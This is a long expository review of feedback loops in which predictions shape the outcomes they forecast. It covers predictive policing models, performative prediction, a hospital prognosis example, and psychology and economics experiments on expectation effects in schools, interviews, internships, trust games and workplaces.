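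Critics objected that PredPol did not forecast drug crime, and that people do not always take drugs where they live. In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum replied that drug crime was the useful case because health surveys provide an independent measure of it. As for where people take drugs, about 65% of the recorded incidents involved possession, and most drug use happens indoors. This answer is less convincing for drug sales, which Lum accepts are less likely to take place near the seller's home. Isaac (2018), in *Human in the Loop*, adds that a PredPol lobbyist had listed drug crimes among those the company could predict in emails to the San Francisco police. Still, as The Markup (2021) noted, the study did not use any forecasts that PredPol had made for a police force.

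### An urn with two districts

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, looked for the mathematical reason behind the Oakland result. They reduced the problem to one police officer, two districts and an urn of coloured balls:

1. The urn starts with red balls for district A and black balls for district B, which represent the crimes on record in each.
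2. Every day, the software draws a ball at random and puts it back. The officer patrols the district of that colour.
3. The officer finds a crime with a probability equal to the district's true crime rate.
4. If the officer finds one, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn.

The true crime rates never change, so this is a record loop. It is also partly a learning loop, because the officer learns nothing about the other district that day.

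Suppose first that the two districts have the same crime rate. On average, the urn then keeps its current split, which corresponds to a loop strength of 1 with nothing added from outside. The split eventually settles at a value that depends on the starting balls and on luck in the early draws. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final split is equally likely. If it starts with 609 and 379 balls, the numbers of past incidents that Ensign and colleagues used for Oakland's two busiest districts, the first district will end up with close to 62% of the patrols, even though the crime rates are equal.

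With different crime rates, the split no longer holds steady. The probability that the next new ball belongs to A is

n_A·λ_A / (n_A·λ_A + n_B·λ_B)

where n is the number of balls a district has in the urn and λ is its true crime rate. The right answer would be λ_A / (λ_A + λ_B). The district with more crime gains twice over, since each patrol there finds more and the finds bring more patrols. Ensign and colleagues prove that its share of the patrols eventually approaches 100%, however small the difference in crime rates. Their example is a district with a rate of 10% and another with 11%.

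The table shows these two districts in a simplified version of the model. A police force makes 1,000 patrols a month and divides them between the districts in proportion to the crimes that patrols found in each one the month before.

| Month | Patrols in A | Patrols in B | Crimes found in A | Crimes found in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 50 | 55 |
| 2 | 476 | 524 | 48 | 58 |
| 3 | 452 | 548 | 45 | 60 |
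| 11 | 278 | 722 | 28 | 79 |
| 26 | 84 | 916 | 8 | 101 |
| 51 | 8 | 992 | 1 | 109 |

The ratio of B's patrols to A's grows by 10% every month. A force that knew the true crime rates and wanted to match patrols to crime would always send 52% of its patrols to B.

The force in the table discards data more than a month old, so the runaway is fast. The basic urn keeps every ball, so each new one changes the proportions less as the urn fills up. With 100 balls of each colour at the start, B's average share would be only about 56% after fifty years. The proof shows where the process ends, but the time it takes to get there depends heavily on how much old data the software keeps.

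PredPol gives recent crimes more weight, so Ensign and colleagues also simulated an urn in which each ball had a 1% chance of disappearing every day. They used estimated drug incidents in Oakland as the true rates, which were 3.69 a day in the busiest district and 2.82 in the second busiest. In proportion to these rates, the busiest district should have received 56.7% of the patrols, but over 1,000 simulated days the runs converged on sending all patrols there. The same happened when they paired the busiest district with a randomly chosen one that had only seven recorded incidents but an estimated 2.36 a day, although the busiest district's share should have been 61.0%.

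### Crimes that residents report

Real police records also include crimes that residents report, and these arrive whether or not an officer is nearby. Ensign and colleagues add them to the urn with a weight w_r, while the officer's own finds have a weight w_d. If B has the higher crime rate, A's long-run share of the patrols is

x = (1 + κ)/2 − √[((1 + κ)/2)² − λ*κ]

Here λ* is the share that A should have. The ratio κ is the weighted sum of the two districts' reporting rates divided by the weighted difference between their discovery rates. A large κ means that reports dominate the data.

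Suppose that both sources have equal weight and reflect the true rates of 10% and 11%. Then κ is 21 and A's share is 46.4%, so B gets 53.6% of the patrols. B's correct share is 52.4%, and without residents' reports B would have received 100%. With the Oakland rates, the busiest district gets about 60% when paired with the second district and about 66% when paired with the random one, while the correct shares are 56.7% and 61.0%.

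Ensign and colleagues stress that reports do not remove the distortion completely, but in these examples accurate reports prevent most of the runaway feedback. The danger is therefore greatest for offences that residents seldom report, such as drug possession.

Crime reports can also be skewed. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier simulation of Bogotá by Akpinar and colleagues that used only crimes reported by victims. The software placed fewer hotspots in districts where victims report less, regardless of how much crime there was. The simulation did not include patrols, so a feedback loop could not have caused the error.

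### Correcting for where the police went

Ensign and colleagues propose a small change to the urn. When the officer finds a crime, the software draws a second ball and adds a ball for the crime only if the second ball has the other district's colour. The software therefore leaves out 90% of the crimes found in a district that receives 90% of the patrols.

Suppose the force in the table has drifted to 900 patrols in B and 100 in A. It finds 99 crimes in B and 10 in A, so B appears to have about ten times as much crime. The correction keeps about 9.9 of the crimes found in B and 9 of those found in A, which gives the true ratio of the crime rates, 1.1. Survey statisticians get the same ratio by weighting each crime found in inverse proportion to the chance of a patrol in that area, which gives 99/0.9 = 110 for B and 10/0.1 = 100 for A.

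The correction changes the software's input data, so a police force could apply it without access to the vendor's code. Ensign and colleagues tried it on PredPol's algorithm in 300 simulated years for each pair of Oakland districts. Without the correction, the share of patrols varied wildly between runs and did not converge on the right figure. With it, the share still fluctuated a lot, but around the right figure. Residents' reports need separate handling, because discounting them as well would introduce a new error.

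Reweighting cannot help with a district that nobody visits, since there are no finds to weight, so the force has to keep sending some patrols everywhere. This exploration is only a partial remedy on its own. If the force in the table splits 10% of its patrols equally and divides the rest by last month's finds, B's share levels off at about 68%, which is much better than 100% but still too high. If the force also divides each district's finds by the number of patrols there, it gets the true rates of 10% and 11%.

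### When retraining settles down

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) put loops of this kind into a general mathematical form, in the paper that introduced performative prediction to machine learning. Developers normally look for the model settings, θ, that give the smallest average error on a fixed set of data. In the new framework the data are not fixed. D(θ) stands for the distribution of data that results when people act on the predictions of model θ. The model's performative risk is its average error on those data:

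PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over cases z drawn from D(θ)

The function ℓ measures the error on a single case. A developer who changes θ changes both the predictions and the data used to judge them.

The framework distinguishes two kinds of solution. A model is at a stable point if no other model would do better on the data that this one produces, so retraining gives the same model again. A model is at an optimal point if it has the lowest performative risk, which is measured for each model on the data that model would produce.

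A version of Perdomo and colleagues' example makes the difference clearer. Groups A and B are the same size, and 60% of A and 40% of B would succeed if nobody made a forecast. A model predicts a success rate of 50% + θ for A and 50% − θ for B. People respond to the forecast, which raises A's rate by 0.3 × θ and lowers B's by the same amount. Each retraining then sets θ to 10 percentage points plus 0.3 times its previous value. This is the earlier loop formula with a loop strength of 0.3.

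| Model | Predicted rates (A, B) | Actual rates (A, B) | Actual gap | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 60%, 40% | 63%, 37% | 26 points | 0.234 |
| Stable point | 64.3%, 35.7% | 64.3%, 35.7% | 28.6 points | 0.230 |
| Optimal point | 75%, 25% | 67.5%, 32.5% | 35 points | 0.225 |

At the stable point every forecast comes true, and the gap is 8.6 points wider than it would be without forecasts. The optimal model, which has the lowest average error of the three, exaggerates the difference between the groups. This makes its forecasts wrong by 7.5 points but pushes the outcomes towards the extremes, where they are easier to predict. It also produces the widest gap. "Optimal" here refers only to prediction error, so a developer who cares about the gap would have to include it in the measure of error.

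Retraining reaches a stable point if people's response to the model is weak enough. The condition that Perdomo and colleagues prove is

ε < γ/β

- ε is the most that the data can shift when the model's settings change by one unit.
- β limits how abruptly the slope of the error can change when the data or the settings change.
- γ measures how sharply the error curves upwards on either side of its lowest point.

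Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. If this factor is 0.5, ten rounds remove more than 99.9% of the distance. If any one of the conditions fails, retraining can continue forever without reaching a stable point. Suppose drivers always avoid a road when its congestion forecast is 0.5 or more, and always jam it when the forecast is lower. The software will then alternate between predicting a jam when the road will be empty and predicting an empty road when it will be jammed.

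Perdomo and colleagues also show that stable and optimal points lie close together when the response is weak and the error function is well behaved. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which a system meets the condition for convergence and retraining leads to the model with the highest performative risk.

### Good forecasts about patients who lose treatment

Van Amsterdam and colleagues imagined a cancer hospital that reserves radiotherapy for the patients with the best outlook, and this example can be worked through in numbers. Doctors make similar decisions in practice, for example when they use prognostic scores for small cell lung cancer to avoid burdening patients with treatment they expect to be futile.

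Suppose the hospital has 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones, and has always given everyone radiotherapy. Six months after treatment, 60 of the patients with slow-growing tumours and 40 of those with fast-growing tumours are alive. Radiotherapy makes no difference to slow-growing tumours, but only 20 of the patients with fast-growing tumours would have survived without it. The hospital's new model correctly predicts survival rates of 60% and 40% from the old records. The hospital decides to treat only patients with a predicted rate above 50%.

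| Policy | Survivors, slow-growing | Survivors, fast-growing | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.60 |
| Treat only the better prognosis | 60 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.71 |

The AUC is a standard measure of how well a model ranks patients. It is the probability that a randomly chosen survivor had a better forecast than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counted as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. For a model with only two forecasts, the AUC is the average of the share of survivors who had the good forecast and the share of deaths that had the bad one. Under the old policy, both shares were 60%. Under the new one, they are 60 out of 80 and 80 out of 120, so the AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 even though using the model has caused 20 more deaths.

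Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, if a treatment never makes patients worse and the hospital gives it only to those with the better forecast, the AUC cannot fall, however good the model was beforehand. In simulations with moderate treatment effects, some harmful policies raised the AUC by more than 0.1.

For the same reason, the AUC can fall when a model helps patients. If the hospital had originally treated nobody, 60 low-risk and 20 high-risk patients would have survived. Using the model to give radiotherapy to the high-risk group would then raise survival in that group to 40 and lower the AUC from 0.71 to 0.60. If the hospital withdrew the model because the AUC had fallen, survival in the high-risk group would drop back to 20. Interpreting a change in AUC therefore requires knowing whether the hospital treated everyone or no one before, and which patients the model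 now selects for treatment.

Calibration does reveal the change in the first example, where the model predicts 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours but only 20% survive. The calibration theorem mentioned earlier implies this mismatch. It also implies that a model that stays calibrated after deployment has had no effect, so a hospital that praises a model for staying calibrated is not praising it for helping patients.

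However, the poor calibration is the only sign in the data that something is wrong, and routine retraining, which developers use to keep models accurate, removes it. If the hospital responds by retraining the model on the new records, the model will predict 60% and 20%. The hospital will go on treating the same patients, and the forecasts will be right from then on. The model is now calibrated and at a stable point, but its use still causes 20 additional deaths in every group of 200 patients.

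### Where each loop enters the system

The police force can correct its records by counting finds per patrol, but the hospital cannot learn how untreated patients would have done with radiotherapy by reweighting its new records. The decision feeds back at a different point in each case, and Pagan and colleagues distinguish five kinds of loop on this basis.

| Loop | What the decision changes | Example | Bias it can affect |
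|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who enters the process | Non-native speakers give up on a voice assistant that misunderstands them | Some groups are missing from the data |
| Individual | What people are really like | News recommendations shift a reader's opinions | Real differences that result from past treatment |
| Feature | The information recorded about people | A repaid loan raises the borrower's credit score | Mismeasurement of people's qualities |
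| Model | The data used for training | Police record crime only where they patrol | Some groups are missing from the data |
| Outcome | The result that the model tries to predict | A high interest rate makes a borrower default | Mismeasurement of people's qualities |

The urn contains a model loop. The hospital's loop is an outcome loop, which only a trial or other evidence about the treatment's effect can reveal. Several loops can run at once. For example, a lender's decisions may change an applicant's finances, credit score and chance of default, as well as who applies for a loan.

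Pagan and colleagues simulated the loops on a website that recommends one item to 1,000 users from two groups. In the sampling loop, users who did not get the recommendation left, and newcomers tended to come from whichever group was larger. The group with less interest in the item shrank from 504 users to 89. The feature loop instead removed a bias. The website at first underestimated one group's interest, but accurate data from users' clicks corrected the estimate. This correction depends on recording everyone's clicks accurately, whereas the police in the urn model don't record crime in the district they don't visit.

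### Newer simulations

Until recently, most simulations of predictive policing compared the software with an ideal in which patrols match true crime. Because a police chief has to choose between the software and some other imperfect method, Semsar and colleagues compared PredPol's algorithm with hot spots policing, an older practice in which analysts map where past crimes were densest and send officers there. Using records from Baltimore, they ran 20 simulations of 300 days in each of eight settings, which differed in the number of officers, the types of crime and whether residents reported any crimes.

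Both methods produced feedback loops. On average over the 300 days, PredPol detected the largest share of crimes in seven of the eight settings and had the smallest difference in police presence between Black and White neighbourhoods in five. By the last day, a version of hot spots policing with a year's memory detected the most crime in six settings. Semsar and colleagues warn that PredPol's bias grew faster, so a longer simulation might favour hot spots policing. But the evidence on speed is mixed, because in five settings the racial difference in average police presence drifted fastest under hot spots policing with one month's memory.

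Another unexpected result was that both methods tended to send more officers to White neighbourhoods when the simulation used all types of crime, unlike in Oakland. A loop strengthens whatever pattern it starts from, and that pattern varies between cities and types of crime. The Baltimore results also weaken the idea that a police force can escape the loop by cancelling its software contract, because analysts using a map of past crimes can create a loop too.

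Researchers disagree about whether the data or the algorithm is to blame. Semsar and colleagues contrast the Bogotá study, which attributed the problem to the data, with a 2022 study by Chapman and colleagues that used both crime data from Kent, England, and invented data. Hotspots emerged within 48 simulated days even when crimes were spread at random, but not when the feedback was switched off. Chapman and colleagues blamed the model, but Semsar and colleagues point out that only the ten top-ranked areas received police, so the shortage of officers could have created the hotspots by itself.

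Research on performative prediction has similarly moved from studying whether a system stabilizes to studying whether the result is worth having. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes how to find predictors that shape the data and whose forecasts no practical test can distinguish from the real outcomes. It also discusses whether such predictors have any value. The hospital's retrained model suggests they can have very little. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) reviews the field, including methods that slow retraining to avoid large jumps and methods that combine stability with protection for groups that appear rarely in the data.

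### What the models assume

Nearly all of the policing models hold crime constant, but patrols may deter offenders or drive them elsewhere. If extra patrols reduce crime in a district, police will find less crime there, and this will partly counteract the feedback loop. Pagan and colleagues cite a model of inspections in which incidents fall at sites that inspectors visit and rise at sites that they neglect.

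The results also depend on how much crime officers are assumed to detect. In the Baltimore simulation, each officer in a neighbourhood has an assumed, unmeasured 50% chance of detecting any given crime there, so one officer detects half of all crimes, two detect 75% and three 87.5%. *FairSense* (2025), a method for simulating fairness over long periods, likewise assumes that police are more likely to discover incidents near predicted hotspots. Such assumptions are more plausible for drug offences than for burglary, because a burglary that the victim phones in would enter the records without any patrol.

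Most models treat residents' reports as independent of policing. Ensign and colleagues assume that reports track true crime, and acknowledge that their correction may fail otherwise. Semsar and colleagues give every crime the same 40% chance of being reported, based on national figures, so their simulation cannot represent lower reporting in neighbourhoods that distrust the police. Isaac cites two studies that suggest policing affects reporting. One found that theft victims were slightly more likely to go to the police in cities with larger forces. The other estimated that emergency calls from minority neighbourhoods in Milwaukee fell by 22,200 after officers there beat Frank Jude. If heavy policing discourages calls, residents' reports will limit the feedback loop less than the urn model implies, and may even cause the record to understate crime in heavily policed neighbourhoods.

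Officers and doctors may also ignore the software, but the models assume they always follow it. In the urn model, the officer goes wherever the drawn ball indicates, and in the hospital model, doctors withhold treatment from every patient below the threshold. The simplified setting of van Amsterdam and colleagues also excludes hospitals where doctors already decided case by case.

Perdomo and colleagues also assume that the same model always produces the same data, whenever someone deploys it. The urn model does not satisfy this assumption, because its next draw depends on every ball that earlier patrols have added. The assumption may also fail for people. For example, a student who has heard discouraging forecasts for ten years may respond to an encouraging one differently than a new student would.

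## Laboratory experiments on expectations and behaviour

The models of employers and software assume that people respond to how others judge and treat them. Psychologists and economists test this by assigning expectations or treatments at random, so that any later difference comes from the assignment or from chance. Each experiment isolates one or two links of the loop, such as how a belief about people affects their treatment, or how that treatment affects their behaviour.

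### Pupils named at random

In 1965 the psychologist Robert Rosenthal and the school principal Lenore Jacobson told teachers at an American elementary school that a test had identified pupils who were about to make unusual intellectual progress. They had in fact chosen the names at random, so the named pupils differed from their classmates only in what their teachers expected of them (Rosenthal and Jacobson, 1968, *Pygmalion in the Classroom*).

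A year later, the 65 named pupils had gained an average of 12.2 points on an IQ test, and the 255 others had gained 8.4. A difference this large would arise by chance about twice in a hundred experiments. The table shows the gains in each grade.

| Grade | Number of named pupils | Average gain, named pupils | Average gain, other pupils | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 27.4 | 12.0 | 15.4 |
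| 2 | 12 | 16.5 | 7.0 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 14 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0.0 |
| 4 | 12 | 5.6 | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 9 | 17.4 | 17.5 | 0.0 |
| 6 | 11 | 10.0 | 10.7 | −0.7 |

Nearly all of the advantage came from 19 children in the first two grades, and the dispute over the data concerns scores at that age. In those grades, even the pupils who had not been named gained an average of 27 points on the reasoning part of the test within a year. Robert Thorndike, a specialist in educational testing, objected in a 1968 review that one first-grade class had started with an average reasoning IQ of about 31, which would imply severe intellectual disability in a whole class of ordinary pupils. Naming children at random prevents systematic bias, but when scores are this erratic, a group of 19 can easily end up well ahead by chance.

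The results for boys and girls also look unstable. In the first two grades, the named girls gained 40 points more in reasoning than the other girls, while the named boys gained 11 points less than the other boys. Rosenthal and Jacobson report in a footnote that when the experiment was repeated in two middle-class Midwestern schools, the named children had no advantage in total IQ after eight months. In reasoning, the pattern was reversed, and Rosenthal and Jacobson had no explanation for this. Named boys gained over 16 points and other boys less than 9, while named girls gained about 5 and other girls about 15.

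The experiment also tested only high expectations, so it did not measure how much harm a low expectation does. For ethical reasons, few researchers would tell teachers that randomly chosen children were going to fall behind. The teachers' expectations were also about individual pupils rather than a group. The school's Mexican pupils gained somewhat more from being named than the others did, but the difference was not statistically significant.

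### White applicants who got the colder interview

The Oak School experiment did not show what the teachers had done differently. *The Nonverbal Mediation of Self-Fulfilling Prophecies in Interracial Interaction* (Word, Zanna and Cooper, 1974) examined differences in treatment in job interviews. In the first experiment, white interviewers who did not know the study's purpose questioned Black and white applicants whom the researchers had trained. With Black applicants, the interviewers showed less "immediacy", meaning behaviour that creates closeness, such as sitting nearer. They also made more speech errors and ended the interview sooner.

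In the second experiment, Word and colleagues trained white interviewers to behave in one of these two ways, and all the applicants were white. Judges rated the applicants who got the colder treatment as performing worse. These applicants also sat further away and thought the interviewer less competent and less friendly.

The study's main strength is that every applicant in the second experiment was white, so differences between Black and white applicants cannot explain the worse performances. An employer who watched only the interviews would have seen real differences in performance and might have concluded that the weaker applicants were less able, although only the interviewer's manner had varied.

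The study provides less evidence about how the loop starts. The researchers did not measure what the first group of interviewers believed about Black applicants, so the interviewers' coldness might have come from a stereotype, from dislike or from unease with strangers of another race. The second experiment also changed several behaviours together, so it cannot show which of them harmed the applicants' performance. Doing badly in an interview also does not mean that an applicant has lost ability. The same applicants might have done well with a friendlier interviewer the next day, unless they had already been rejected because of the first interview.

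### Managers who think interests are innate

Aday, Engstrom and Schmader (2025), in *Gender Essentialism Leads to Biased Learning Opportunities That Shape Women's Career Interests*, measured a belief and the treatment that follows from it, then tested how that treatment affects other people. The treatment is an offer of work experience, so their three studies are also closer to career guidance.

In Study 1, 292 professionals from science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) imagined that they managed interns at a technology company. There were 205 men and 81 women, and the rest gave another answer or none. All of them read an article saying that men and women differ in their interests and that this helps explain why few women work in technology. They then rated how far they thought such differences were biological and how far social. Because everyone had read the same claim, the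 study could focus on how people explained it.

The managers then chose between two interns 16 times, and eight of those choices were between a woman and a man. Half of the teams worked mainly with people, for example by interpreting clients' needs, and half with systems, for example by maintaining servers. The interns were first-year students with no relevant experience, according to an interview with Toni Schmader in UBC Psychology's *Nature vs. nurture beliefs are still holding women back in STEM*.

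The odds of choosing the woman were 2.10 times as high for a people-focused team as for a systems team. If women got half of the contested places overall, this ratio would give them 59% of the places on people-focused teams and 41% of those on systems teams.

The gap depended on how the managers explained sex differences in interests. On the same assumption, the results imply the following shares for managers whose views lay one standard deviation from the average:

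| Manager's explanation | Women's share of people-focused places | Women's share of systems places |
|---|---|---|
| More biological | 64% | 35% |
| Average | 59% | 41% |
| More social | 54% | 47% |

This pattern remained when Aday and colleagues controlled for how large each manager thought the sex differences in interest and ability were. Managers who favoured biological explanations more often reported trying to match interns to their natural interests instead of helping them develop new ones. This resembles the "process mistake" that King and Mertens describe, since a manager who thinks interests are fixed has little reason to ask how an assignment might change them.

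Study 1 only measured the managers' views, and people who favour biological explanations may differ from others in many ways. Study 2 therefore randomly assigned 379 men with management experience in male-dominated fields to read a summary of evidence for either a biological or a social explanation. The odds of choosing a woman for a systems team were 0.64 times as high after the biological summary as after the social one (95% confidence interval 0.47 to 0.87). For people-focused teams the odds ratio was 1.28, but the interval ran from 0.94 to 1.75, so the summary may have had no effect there.

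Both groups of managers still preferred women for people-focused teams, with an overall odds ratio of 5.08. Part of the increase since Study 1 may have occurred because the researchers kept the four teams that had shown the strongest effects.

Schmader told UBC that the bias diminished when managers read the social article, and concluded that "education helped". The experiment doesn't quite establish this, because no third group read a neutral article. The social article may have reduced the bias, the biological one may have increased it, or both may have happened.

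### What the offers did to women's interests

In Study 3, the researchers put 300 women in their first or second year at university in the interns' position. The women filled in a questionnaire about their personality and working style and read that a manager would use it to recommend teams for them, but the researchers assigned the recommendations at random. Half saw a stereotyped list with 12 people-focused and 4 systems teams, and half saw a counter-stereotyped list with 6 people-focused and 10 systems teams. The teams came in eight pairs, and the women chose one from each pair.

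The women's choices reveal little about their preferences. Random picks would have averaged two systems teams from the stereotyped list and five from the other. The women averaged 1.4 and 4.1, so they leaned towards people-focused work whichever list they saw. The difference between the two groups was no larger than the lists alone would produce, and Aday and colleagues acknowledge that chance could explain it.

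The ratings of interest are better evidence, because every woman rated the same four teams before and after seeing her list. On seven-point scales, the balance of interest moved 0.40 points towards people-focused work among women who saw the stereotyped list, and 0.33 points towards systems work among those who saw the other list. These changes differed by 0.66 standard deviations, a moderate to large effect for such a brief experience. A second measure, of how well the women could picture themselves in each kind of role, showed a smaller difference of 0.37.

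A typical manager would probably have less influence than this. The researchers modelled the lists on the choices of managers in Study 1 with extreme views, about two standard deviations from the average. Systems work made up 25% of one list and 63% of the other. Based on the table above, managers with a more biological view would give a woman 35% of her assignments on systems teams, and managers with a more social view would give her 46%. This 11-point gap is less than a third of the 38-point gap that the women in Study 3 experienced.

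The reason their interests shifted is also uncertain. The women thought the manager had based the recommendations on their own answers, so they may have read the list as feedback about what suited them. The result is relevant to career tests and counsellors, which give the same impression. But an employer who openly assigned work by lottery might not have the same effect.

Giving every woman the counter-stereotyped list would also have had drawbacks. The list made women who scored higher on interest in systems than on interest in people keener to stay at the company, but it made women with the opposite profile less keen.

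Studies 1 and 2 tested whether beliefs affect how people are treated, and Study 3 tested whether that treatment affects their interests. No manager learned how the women's interests had changed, so the studies did not test how the outcome affects the next prediction or follow the whole loop over time. The studies also relied on imagined jobs and measured interests within a single session. Fewer than 8% of the participants guessed the hypothesis, so a wish to please the researchers probably does not explain the results. However, the women's answers may be a poor guide to which degree they would choose two years later. Nobody tested how men respond to such lists, although Schmader plans to study what discourages men from teaching and care work.

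### Telling people what an algorithm predicts about them

Bauer and Gill (2023), in *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, told people outright how an algorithm expected them to behave, whereas Study 3 only implied the prediction. Their 566 participants played the borrower in a game for real money, with each unit worth ten cents. An investor has 10 units and can keep them or give them to the borrower, which triples them to 30. The borrower then decides how many to return, if any. The investor gains only if the borrower returns more than 10.

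Before the game, the borrowers answered a questionnaire. A machine-learning model used 12 of their answers to predict whether they would return more than 10 units. The model had been right 63% of the time on earlier data. Bauer and Gill compared a baseline group, which heard nothing about predictions, with four groups that did. The four groups differed in whether the prediction came from the model or from human experts, and in whether the investor had seen it. Borrowers in the baseline group returned 12.15 units on average.

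| Source of the prediction | Had the investor seen it? | Units returned if predicted to return more than 10 | Units returned if predicted to return 10 or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | Yes | 13.45 | 9.13 |
| Algorithm | No | 13.22 | 10.45 |
| Human experts | Yes | 13.77 | 12.03 |
| Human experts | No | 13.58 | 10.74 |

Repayments moved towards the prediction even when the investor had not seen it. Bauer and Gill attribute this to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first figure or label one sees. A borrower who is told "you will return more than 10" takes this as a hint about what is normal.

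The investor's knowledge mattered only after an unfavourable prediction. Borrowers who learned that their investor had seen the prediction and invested anyway returned less than borrowers whose investor had not seen it. They seem to have treated the investor's knowledge as an excuse. They guessed that such an investor expected only 5.79 units back, compared with 12.56 in the baseline group.

When the same warning came from human experts, borrowers guessed almost as low, at 6.37 units, yet returned 12.03. Bauer and Gill suggest that borrowers assumed investors had more faith in experts than in algorithms, and so saw ignoring an expert as an act of trust that deserved a reward. That assumption was wrong, since investors rated experts and algorithms as about equally accurate.

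The effect also depended on whether the score was correct. Bauer and Gill used a separate survey question to estimate how generous each borrower was by nature. In the group whose investors had seen the algorithm's prediction, generous borrowers with a wrong, unfavourable score returned 9.49 units, compared with 13.73 among generous borrowers in the baseline group. Less generous borrowers with a wrong, favourable score returned 12.46, compared with 9.41 in the baseline group. Correct scores had no significant effect. Because borrowers with wrong scores behaved more as predicted, the same model was 19.4% more accurate in this group than in the baseline group. If it had been retrained on these repayments, its errors would have become part of its training data.

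The labels "right" and "wrong" are approximate, because the survey question identified only 63.4% of the baseline borrowers correctly. The borrowers also had to state what they would return under both possible predictions before learning which one applied to them. This method is common in economics and gives twice as much data, but seeing the two cases side by side may have encouraged borrowers to answer them differently.

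The predictions were about individuals, but they could create a gap between groups if errors were more common for one group than another. Suppose two groups consist entirely of generous people, and the algorithm wrongly gives an unfavourable score to 20% of group A and 40% of group B. If disclosure lowers each of these people's repayments by 4.2 units, as in the experiment, group B will return about 0.8 units less than group A on average. An analyst who later compared repayments would find a real difference between the groups, even though they are equally generous.

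Every borrower in the game had the chance to prove a prediction wrong, whereas in real life people with bad scores often get no loan or job at all. Investors in a pilot study ignored an unfavourable prediction in only 15.4% of cases, so only a minority of people would be affected by learning that someone had taken a risk on them. Anchoring could affect anyone who sees their own score. Contracts, reputation and the threat of legal action would also give real borrowers less freedom to change how much they repay.

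### The case that expectation effects are small

The psychologist Lee Jussim has argued for decades that his colleagues exaggerate such findings. In *Précis of Social Perception and Social Reality* (2015), he accepts that self-fulfilling prophecies are real and "occasionally quite powerful", but concludes that they are on average "weak, fragile, and fleeting". In his view, people's expectations usually match what happens because they were accurate to begin with.

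Jussim maintains that the early research never showed powerful or widespread effects, and his chapter on it lists reviews in which the average effect ranges from small to moderate. In Rosenthal and Jacobson's study, for example, the named pupils' advantage of 3.8 IQ points amounts to about 0.3 standard deviations of the pupils' gains, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.12 between being named and gaining more. Being named therefore accounts for between 1% and 2% of the variation in gains.

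In a 2005 review of research on teachers, Jussim and Kent Harber estimated that the effect of an expectation is usually a correlation of 0.1 to 0.2. They found that the effects were more likely to fade than to build up over time, but acknowledged that effects may be larger among pupils from stigmatised groups. That possible exception is important here because an average over all pupils can hide it.

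Jussim also applies his argument about accuracy to beliefs about groups. In *Unasked Questions About Stereotype Accuracy*, Jussim, Stevens and Honeycutt (2018) call the accuracy of stereotypes one of the largest and most replicable effects in social psychology, though they note that not all stereotypes are accurate. They measure accuracy by comparing what people believe about a group with a standard such as census data. They also complain that for decades psychologists declared stereotypes inaccurate without making this comparison.

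The comparison is a good test of whether a belief is true today, but it cannot rule out a strong loop, because the invented counsellor would have passed it too. The small effects in experiments are a more serious objection, because they are direct evidence of how much a person's behaviour changes in response to an expectation.

### Whether small effects add up

A common reply is that a person meets many decision-makers, and small effects can accumulate if most of their decisions favour the same group. Suppose a woman and a man each go through ten assignments under different managers. Based on the average pattern in Study 1, each assignment has a 41% chance of being on a systems team for her and a 59% chance for him. On average, she would get about four systems assignments and he would get about six. If a technical job later requires at least six, she has an 18% chance of qualifying and he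 has a 61% chance.

This calculation assumes that all the managers share the bias and that every assignment has a permanent effect. Aday and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment by Stephanie Madon and colleagues as some evidence that such effects accumulate. Participants gave men and women stereotyped sets of magazines to choose from, and observers then judged the readers in more stereotyped terms. The evidence is modest because the experiment ultimately measured the observers' impressions, not a lasting change in the readers.

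Repeated effects on the same person build up more when each one fades slowly. The loop formula also describes this build-up if d is the yearly push from other people's expectations and k is the share of the accumulated effect that survives to the next year. A push of 1 point a year eventually builds up to 10 points if 90% survives each year, but to only about 1.4 points if 30% does. If the effects are "fleeting", as Jussim says, k is low.

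The two kinds of accumulation can also differ in how long they last. A woman's shift in interest might disappear within a week, while the systems assignment she did not get stays missing from her CV for years. A single-session experiment can measure the initial shift, but researchers would have to follow participants for much longer to learn how much of it remains and how much missing assignments harm their careers.

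## Field studies in schools, workplaces and neighbourhoods

A manager who expects little of a worker and then sees poor results may have caused them or may have judged the worker correctly. Outside the laboratory, researchers can seldom assign expectations at random to find out which, so they look for settings where something unrelated to a person's prospects, such as a scheduling program or a school's class lists, determined which manager or teacher the person had. These studies also follow people through weeks or years of real work and schooling.

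### Cashiers who changed managers from day to day

Glover, Pallais and Pariente (2017), in *Discrimination as a Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, studied 204 newly hired cashiers in 34 stores of a French grocery chain. The cashiers had six-month contracts and, unlike their senior colleagues, no say in their working hours. A computer program set the shifts to match expected demand, so each cashier worked with different managers on different days. French law forbids asking workers about their ethnicity, so the researchers counted the 28% of cashiers with North African or sub-Saharan African names as minority workers.

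The managers took an Implicit Association Test (IAT), which measures how quickly people sort words on a screen. Managers get a higher bias score if they sort faster when North African names, rather than French names, share a side of the screen with words such as "incompetent". Two-thirds had scores that researchers usually class as moderate to severe bias.

Glover and colleagues compared the same cashier's results on days when she worked under different managers. Her skill does not change with the manager, so a manager's accurate judgement of it cannot explain why her results change with the schedule. Because biased managers might also be worse managers in general, the researchers compared the change in minority cashiers' results with the change in majority cashiers'. The table shows what happened when a manager was one standard deviation more biased.

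| Measure | Average | Change for majority cashiers | Change for minority cashiers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days absent | 1.6% | −0.2 points | +0.8 points | +1.0 point |
| Minutes worked beyond the schedule | about 0 | 0 | −3.3 | −3.3 |
| Articles scanned per minute | 18.5 | +0.14 | −0.14 | −0.28 |
| Seconds between customers | 28.7 | −0.6 | +0.6 | +1.2 |

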